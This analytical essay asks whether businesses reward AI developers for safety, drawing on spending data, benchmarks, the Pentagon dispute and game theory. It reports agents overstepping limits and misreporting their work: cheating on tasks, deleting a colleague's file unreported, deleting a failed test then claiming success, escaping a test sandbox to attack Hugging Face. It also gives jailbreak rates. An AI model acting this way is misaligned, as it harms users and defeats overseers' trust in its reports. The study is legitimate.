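In January 2026, a16z published a survey of 100 executives at large companies, chosen from a vendor's database and not at random. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, which the executives consistently attributed to rapid gains in its models' capability. More than a third of companies preferred closed models to open ones, partly for data security. About 80 per cent were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024. Sixty-five per cent preferred AI products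 from established software suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing.

Other surveys also find that buyers care about security. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026) covers 306 senior executives in 38 countries, who prioritised security and integration and favoured predictable prices. Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* (2026) reports that buyers wanted a choice of models, control over costs and protection for their proprietary data. These measures mostly protect the buyer. An executive who wants to keep company data private may not care whether the developer tests if its models can help with biological weapons.

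Price may matter more as models become more alike. AI Spectrum India quotes a chief information officer who said that all the models now perform well enough for most tasks, so price has become much more important. This customer would apparently choose the cheaper of two equally capable models, although a developer could in principle win such a customer by being safer.

In a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, conducted for the software company Dataiku, 81 per cent expected to rely on at least two model providers in 2026. Using several providers makes it easier to move work away from a careless developer, but also towards a cheaper or more capable one.

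Purchases are better evidence of demand for safety than stated priorities, because an executive can call security a priority in a survey without giving anything up for it.

### Why businesses choose Claude

Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused developer and has been very successful with businesses. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, connects the two. Many business customers believe it is harder to make Claude reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. An executive at Salesforce, which sells business software, said its customers, especially those in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure.

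This is some of the best evidence that demand for safety has affected a commercial relationship. It comes from industries legally required to protect their customers' data, so some of the demand probably depends on regulation, and these companies might pay less to avoid leaks if the penalties were lighter.

Anthropic's sales material also appeals to the buyer's own interests. *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an Anthropic leaflet from the Claude 3.5 period, promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". It quotes an executive at nCino, a banking software company, who said one of the first things nCino asked providers about was their trust and security policies. The executive said Anthropic seemed to be ahead on these, but was also impressed by the model's performance. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they show that some customers care about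 safety but not how many do.

There is more evidence that customers choose a model for its capability. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it performs better at the tasks they care about, above all coding. The design software company Figma built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, adopted Claude for some office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Amazon's cloud service also made Claude easy for many companies to buy.

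Spending data fit this explanation. According to Kharazian, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Businesses also buy more powerful models as they gain experience. Kharazian finds that models costing more than $15 per million output tokens make up 25 per cent of a business's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, and 64 per cent by the 21st month.

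Kahn reports that rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Anthropic's in late 2025, so low prices don't explain Anthropic's success. Its customers were paying extra for something, but we can't tell from the price how much of the extra was for safety. To measure that, a researcher would need two models that differ in safety but are equally good at coding and equally easy to buy.

Safety and capability also overlap. Anthropic's head of the Americas told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Training a model to follow instructions may make it both more useful and less dangerous, and a developer would then have a commercial reason to do it even if no customer cared about safety. But the overlap gives developers no reason to do safety work that customers don't notice, such as delaying a release to test for rare, catastrophic failures.

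Demand for safety could change as businesses use AI for other work. Between June and October 2026, customer service and support grew from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could classify. These buyers may care more about safeguards, because a chatbot that insults a customer or invents a refund policy embarrasses the company that uses it. But Kharazian expects such work to go to faster and cheaper models.

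### Sales and measured conduct

Independent tests make it possible to compare sales with how models behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was asked to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

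The table sets the results for three developers beside Ramp's figures for October.

| Developer | Model tested | Runs in which it cheated | Businesses paying the developer | Change from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40.6% | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 44.8% | +1.1 points |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 6.3% | +2.2 points |

The two developers whose agents cheat least have by far the most customers, which is consistent with businesses rewarding good conduct. But they also make some of the most capable models, and SpaceXAI, whose agent cheats most, gained customers fastest. Three developers are too few to separate the effects of conduct, capability and price. Gray Swan published its results after October, so buyers could not have used them.

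A buyer that does use them can trust some differences more than others. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A buyer can therefore be confident that it cheats less than Grok 4.7, but not that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 per cent. Models also rank differently on different risks. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

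Gray Swan also tests safeguards against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Individual attempts to get around the biological safeguards succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers can now see this difference, but a company that uses a model for accounting gains almost nothing from choosing the safer one.

Without such tests, a customer may not notice that its agent has cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It used another AI model to find the cases, and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because that model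 may have missed some.

Misreporting also happens in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported converting the tests. A customer would need to audit about 1,100 sessions with each of two developers to tell reliably that one has a rate of 2 per cent and the other 4 per cent, which a large technology company could do but most small businesses could not.

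Supervision may limit the demand for well-behaved agents. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, just as their other spending does. By the third quarter of 2026, Sundays accounted for 6.3 per cent of weekly use, down from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. This suggests that employees start and supervise most of the work. They can correct some mistakes before these cause harm, so a business loses less by using a careless agent. If businesses let agents work alone for longer, they may be willing to pay more for agents that keep to their instructions.

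### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. This customer wanted fewer restrictions and took its business to a rival, so its demand for safety was negative.

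The refusal is a useful natural experiment because it did little for other customers directly. Preventing the Pentagon from using Claude for surveillance doesn't improve the service a law firm gets from Claude. If the firm rewarded Anthropic anyway, it was either paying to protect other people or treating the refusal as a sign that Anthropic would keep its other promises.

After Anthropic lost its contract on Friday, 27 February, consumers made Claude the most downloaded app in the United States by Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) notes that Claude had never before passed ChatGPT in phone downloads. Some users were boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Fortune's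 *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

This response was so fast that the dispute probably caused it. But the app is free to download, and the dispute gave Claude a lot of publicity, so some people may have downloaded it out of curiosity. The downloads don't show how many people went on to pay.

Business demand rose too, as Ramp's figures show.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change from the previous month |
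|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 points |
| March | 30.6% | +6.2 points |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 points |

Anthropic's share grew most in March, the first full month after the contract ended, but its growth had already accelerated. Its share rose by an average of 1.7 points a month from October to January, and February's increase of 4.9 points was a record at the time, as Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports. Nearly all of February came before the contract ended. If growth would otherwise have continued at February's rate, the dispute added 1.3 points in March, but it may have added nothing if growth was still accelerating for other reasons.

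The dispute could also have driven some businesses away. A company that sells to the Pentagon might have avoided Claude because of the supply chain label, although a judge temporarily blocked the label. The figures show only the net result of any such losses and any gains from businesses that approved of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI isn't a good comparison either, because the same dispute brought it both a contract and a boycott.

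Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes that businesses "shrugged it off". If so, they didn't punish Anthropic for its refusal, but they may not have rewarded it either. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Finding out how many switched because of the dispute would require asking them, or comparing businesses that followed it with similar ones that didn't.

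### Customers' response to incidents

If businesses reward safety, they should also turn away from developers whose agents cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal puts the number of agents at about 1,200. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed further incidents in October.

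Ramp's data show no clear penalty for incidents. OpenAI's share of businesses was higher in September than in April and held steady in October, when Anthropic's share rose. Spending on tokens grew in October by 2.1 per cent for OpenAI and 0.5 per cent for Anthropic, according to Kharazian. In November, spending on OpenAI fell while spending on Anthropic rose. Some customers may have been reacting to OpenAI's incidents, but Anthropic had disclosed incidents too, so the disclosures alone don't explain why spending on the two companies diverged.

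These results are compatible with customers caring about harm, because the agents attacked outside systems during tests and did not damage paying customers' work. The incidents also involved both leading developers, so a business that wanted to avoid both would have had to use a less capable model. And if customers punish a developer for incidents it discloses itself, the developer has a reason to search less thoroughly. Anthropic found its fourth case only after preparing more records to share with an outside evaluator, and then searched about 481 million records for other cases.

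Anthropic's share of businesses rose in April despite outages that spring and what Ramp describes as increasing dissatisfaction with Claude's results. Customers evidently tolerate some unreliability from a model they otherwise prefer.

### Airlines and cars

Airlines have a much longer record of public accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. They compared each airline's share price after a crash with the price expected from movements in the wider market. On average, the airline lost about 1 per cent of its market value, far less than the crash cost society. They found that crashes caused little or no fall in passenger demand before deregulation in 1978, and only weak evidence of a fall afterwards.

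Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell significantly after a crash if the airline was at fault, but not otherwise. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss, so insurers can make carelessness expensive even if passengers hardly react. They could do the same in AI if they charged businesses more for using agents with poor safety records.

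Official investigators determine why an aeroplane crashed and publish their findings, whereas the public often learns of an AI incident from the developer responsible. That developer may also be the only party with the records needed to explain what happened.

Car buyers can compare safety before anyone is hurt. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and since 2007 new cars have had to carry their star ratings on the window label. Each car goes through the same test, so buyers don't need to understand engineering to compare them. A poor result can badly hurt sales. After the Rover 100 received one star from Euro NCAP, the European testing programme, in 1997, its sales fell and Rover stopped making it within about a year. But the car's design dated from 1980, so Rover may have dropped it soon anyway.

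Euro NCAP also rated how well cars protected pedestrians. Carmakers quickly improved protection for people inside the car, but were much slower to improve it for pedestrians, who don't choose the car. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the scores into one overall rating, so that a car could no longer earn top marks while doing badly on pedestrian safety. A combined rating for AI models could similarly lead buyers who want a reliable agent to favour developers with good safeguards against weapons misuse. But AI developers release new models far more often than carmakers release new cars, so testers would have to work much faster.

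### How much care present demand could support

The Pentagon dispute gives a rough idea of how much business a developer can win by protecting people other than its customers. If the dispute did add 1.3 percentage points to Anthropic's share in March, the gain was about 2.6 per cent of the market, because about half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI. That is a safety demand d of 0.26 in the two-developer game. Racing would remain an equilibrium even without a first-mover advantage, because d would have to exceed 1 to eliminate the racing equilibrium.

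This level of demand could still affect which equilibrium developers reach. If a developer makes one early release a year, the short-lived gain estimated from market data gives a first-mover advantage f of about 0.3. A safety demand of 0.26 would then lower the tipping point, which is how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful itself, from 65 to 52 per cent. With five such releases a year, f is about 1.4 and racing is the only equilibrium with or without this demand. These figures depend on the game's invented costs and assume that the dispute caused the extra growth and that the new customers stayed.

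Demand is probably much stronger for reliability, data protection and security, because businesses bear the losses themselves and can check at least some of what they buy. Competition could make developers careful about these risks even while they race in other respects.

The main obstacle to businesses paying for agents that stay within their instructions is a lack of information. Suppose a business runs 10,000 coding sessions a year, an agent severely misreports its success in 2 per cent of them, and each case costs $500 to fix. Halving that rate would save the business $50,000 a year, but the business will pay for the improvement only if it can tell which developer has made it. Public tests like Gray Swan's could therefore increase demand for such agents without any change in what customers want.

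Better information would increase demand for preventing catastrophes much less, because each business would still receive only a tiny part of the benefit. None of the purchases, prices or supplier changes described here show businesses paying a developer to delay a dangerous model, so there is little evidence that business demand could sustain a safety-competitive equilibrium for catastrophic risks.

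## What developers' own conduct shows about the game they are in

Developers know more than outsiders about what safety precautions cost them and what their customers will pay for, so their conduct may show which game they believe they are in. The table lists what a developer would do if the competition were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a safety-competitive market.

| The competition is | If it expects fast rivals | If it knows its rivals are careful | What it needs from a joint rule |
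|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner's dilemma | Fast | Fast | Penalties for breaking the rule |
| A stag hunt | Fast | Careful | Proof that rivals are keeping the rule |
| A safety-competitive market | Careful | Careful | Nothing |

Public support for joint rules fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. In the two-developer game, each developer gets 4 if both are careful and 3 if both are fast, so each would gain 1 from a rule that made both careful. That gain is the same at x = 1.5, a prisoner's dilemma, and at x = 0.6, a stag hunt, because neither developer takes business from the other when they make the same choice. The two games differ only once the rule is in force, when a developer that broke it while its rival kept it would get 4.5 at x = 1.5, more than the 4 from keeping it, but only 3.6 at x = 0.6.

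If developers were competing on safety, they would have little reason to campaign for a safety rule, because they would already be doing what it required. They might still want rules about dangers that their customers don't pay to prevent.

A developer would choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt only when it knows that its rivals are careful. No leading developer has yet slowed down in a way that its rivals could verify, so the evidence comes from what developers have promised.

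### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that competition can make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company aims to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and calls the result a race to the top. Anthropic (2026) says that in such a race "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards.

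*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) sets out the argument that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers build it. On this argument, a careful developer at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers, gain credibility with policymakers and show that its practices work, and rivals will then copy those practices. Customers are therefore only one influence on rivals' behavior. A careful developer may also make it easier for rivals to be careful by working out how to do it.

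The main evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit", though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.

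One objection is that customers reward developers only for fixing faults that customers notice. If a coding model fakes its test results, users complain, and a rival that solves the problem first may win them over. But few customers will notice whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Imitation can also be slow, as when Meta published its first framework 17 months after Anthropic. And if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for most developers to improve.

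Dubach also objects that similar regulatory pressure may have led the companies to similar frameworks independently. The dates give this some support. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its framework days before the February summit.

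Anthropic's defenders can reply that OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments and before California, New York or the EU had adopted their rules. Anthropic's policy may also have helped create the regulatory pressure, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals, but partly through governments, and a market is not safety-competitive if developers are careful because of the law.

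Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between companies, and judges that capabilities spread faster up to May 2026. This comparison shows whether safety practices are keeping up, but not why companies copy one another. A better test would follow a costly practice that no government requires, because regulation could not explain why rivals adopted it.

### The February 2026 policy change

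According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. This promise did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aspires to follow the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

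This is evidence against a safety-competitive market for the most demanding safeguards, because a developer in such a market would adopt them even if its rivals didn't. But competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards may be impossible for any company to build alone, and a company would have to drop a promise to build those in any market. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, of pausing while careless rivals pressed ahead, had not yet arisen, so the change reflects what it expected to happen.

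Anthropic was able to introduce protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own at reasonable cost, and it has kept them. On these safeguards it behaves as a developer would in a market where companies compete on safety, though it may be acting on principle or to comply with the law rather than to satisfy customers.

A developer can face different games for different safeguards. Suppose that safety demand is strong enough to put x at −1.5 in the two-developer game. Against a fast rival, a developer gets 3.5 from being careful and 3 from being fast, so it chooses to be careful. If a more demanding safeguard raised the loss from being careful alone from 3 to 5, the developer would get only 1.5 from being careful and would choose to be fast. Against a careful rival, it would still get 4 from being careful and 1.5 from being fast. It would therefore match its rival in either case,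 so the safeguard would turn a safety-competitive market into a stag hunt.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He also accused them of stalling regulation for years. If they did, neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt easily explains it, since developers in either game would gain from a joint rule. They may have stalled because they expected the rules to be badly designed or to leave out foreign rivals.

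Anthropic has since asked for binding rules. In June 2026 it called for compulsory audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

### Promises that depend on rivals

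Anthropic replaced the unconditional pledge with three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in the February version means roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic requires | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
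| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make the same argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

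A developer in a stag hunt would willingly promise to be careful if its competitors were. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have no reason to keep that promise, because it would do better by pressing ahead while they waited. But Anthropic gives up little at present by making the promise, because it takes effect only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. OpenAI therefore remains careful until it learns that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals works the other way round, since it applies only after Anthropic learns that they are all careful.

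The difference matters when developers know little about one another. Two developers with OpenAI's clause could both stay careful indefinitely, while two that relied only on Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could both keep racing as each waited for evidence that the other was careful. Similarly, two players who copy each other in Domingos and Han's race continue as they both started, whether safe or unsafe. Anthropic's actual position is safer than this comparison suggests because it maintains some safeguards regardless of what its rivals do.

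In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this wording and the three promises. Because Anthropic decides when a pause is warranted and can rewrite the policy, the addition gives rivals little to rely on. In the contest models, one firm's restraint leads others to slow down only if the firm has credibly committed to it.

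### An offer to pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about AI that designs and builds its own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and there were systems for checking that they had.

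A developer in a stag hunt would make such an offer, but critics doubted that it was sincere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a rhetorical move ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead. But racing while rivals race does not show that the offer is insincere, because a developer does this in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma.

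An offer like this is weaker evidence of a developer's intentions if the developer would gain by making it insincerely. In the two-developer game, a developer that intends to be fast gets 3 + x against a careful rival and 3 against a fast one. If x is above 0, it gains by persuading its rival to be careful, so a developer would make the offer whether or not it meant to keep it. If safety demand outweighs the first-mover advantage, x is below 0, and a developer that intends to be fast would prefer a fast rival, so it has no such reason to lie. The game is a stag hunt for any x between −1 and 1, so even in a stag hunt an offer may be no evidence of what a developer intends to do.

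### The September 2026 calls for pacing

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he called for slower growth in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the whole internet.

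He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and without conditions.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs coordination across the industry, and some of it needs government support.
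- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He evidently expects that a company that slowed down alone would lose business. That expectation is further evidence against a safety-competitive market, at least on speed, but it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

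The promise to admit evaluators is more informative because a developer that planned to race in secret would risk exposure by making it. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a developer gains nothing by proving that it is careful, but in a stag hunt the proof may persuade its rivals to be careful too. The promise also fits a safety-competitive market, since customters might value outside checks. However, Amodei called on governments to make other companies match it, which suggests that he didn't expect pressure from customers to be enough. If rivals admit evaluators before any law requires it, that would be much stronger evidence for the race to the top than the spread of safety frameworks is.

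Other leaders responded within days. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). These statements committed neither company to anything. Employees were also an audience, and a chief executive might endorse a slowdown partly to keep staff from leaving. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026).

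OpenAI's actions that month are mixed evidence on whether it was racing. Gibson reports that it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, apparently without any assurance that rivals would wait. Speed is therefore not always the better choice for OpenAI, whatever its rivals do. But the delay came soon after its agents had attacked another company, so it may reflect fear of liability or regulation as much as demand from customers. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman also postponed OpenAI's flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Dismissing such concerns is what one would expect of a company that was racing.

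### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack other systems.
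- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord is voluntary, sets no limit on the speed of development, and leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

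Signing the accord fits all three hypotheses. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma could sign because the accord doesn't require them to slow down and has no penalties. In a stag hunt, they could sign hoping for assurance about their rivals, and in a safety-competitive market they might already have most of the controls. Whether they comply will be more revealing, but the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals will learn little unless the companies publish the results.

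The companies may have left out a speed limit because the government didn't want one, rather than because none of them would have kept it. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. Antitrust law also discourages companies from agreeing on a speed limit themselves. Felstead explains that US courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement. Developers in a stag hunt could therefore fail to agree on a pause even if every one of them would keep it.

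### What could move developers from racing to restraint

The evidence so far suggests that developers do not compete on the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic's conditional promises and its decision to admit evaluators fit a stag hunt somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma, but this evidence is weak and comes mostly from one company. If the game is a stag hunt, better assurance about what other developers will do could be enough to change the outcome, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require a change in payoffs.

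Public statements are unlikely to provide enough assurance. With x at 0.6, a developer must be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will be careful. Five of the accord's signatories develop frontier models, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. If one careless developer is enough to make care a mistake for the rest, and the developers decide independently, each must be about 95 per cent confident that each of the other four will be careful.

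The accord could also make assurance easier by reducing what a developer loses by being careful alone, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If that loss fell from 3 to 2 in the two-developer game, the tipping point would fall from 80 to 60 per cent.

Verification would give developers better grounds for confidence than statements do. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. These contracts would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement between rivals, but they would still carry some risk because one company's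 failed test would restrict another's output.

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more effective but create a legal difficulty, because they also help to prove that competitors made an agreement. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A law could also impose penalties, so it would work in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in a stag hunt.

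A leader could also wait for its rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, if it expected them to stop racing once they caught up. Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant. Its other promise would then continue the restraint only if there was strong evidence by that point that all its competitors had contained the risk. Otherwise, Anthropic would have given up its lead in return for a temporary delay. Recent leads may also have been too short for the first promise to matter much, because it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

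Finally, many buyers could adopt a safety standard at once. With the first-mover advantage f at 2.6, safety demand must exceed 3.6 to eliminate the racing equilibrium. If buyers ignored safety, a fast developer competing with a careful one would get 7.6 of the market's 10, so buyers would have to move about 47 per cent of the fast developer's business to the careful one. They could later relax the standard somewhat without restarting the race.

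Relatively few buyers might be enough, because a few large customers account for most of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in Ramp's data. But each buyer would be tempted to abandon the standard, since its choice barely changes its own expected loss from a catastrophe. The buyers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and would need contracts, insurers or regulators to hold them to the standard. The standard would also have to cover conduct that buyers could check. They could ask developers to publish the external audits that the accord calls for, but this would reward developers for having good controls rather than for slowing down.
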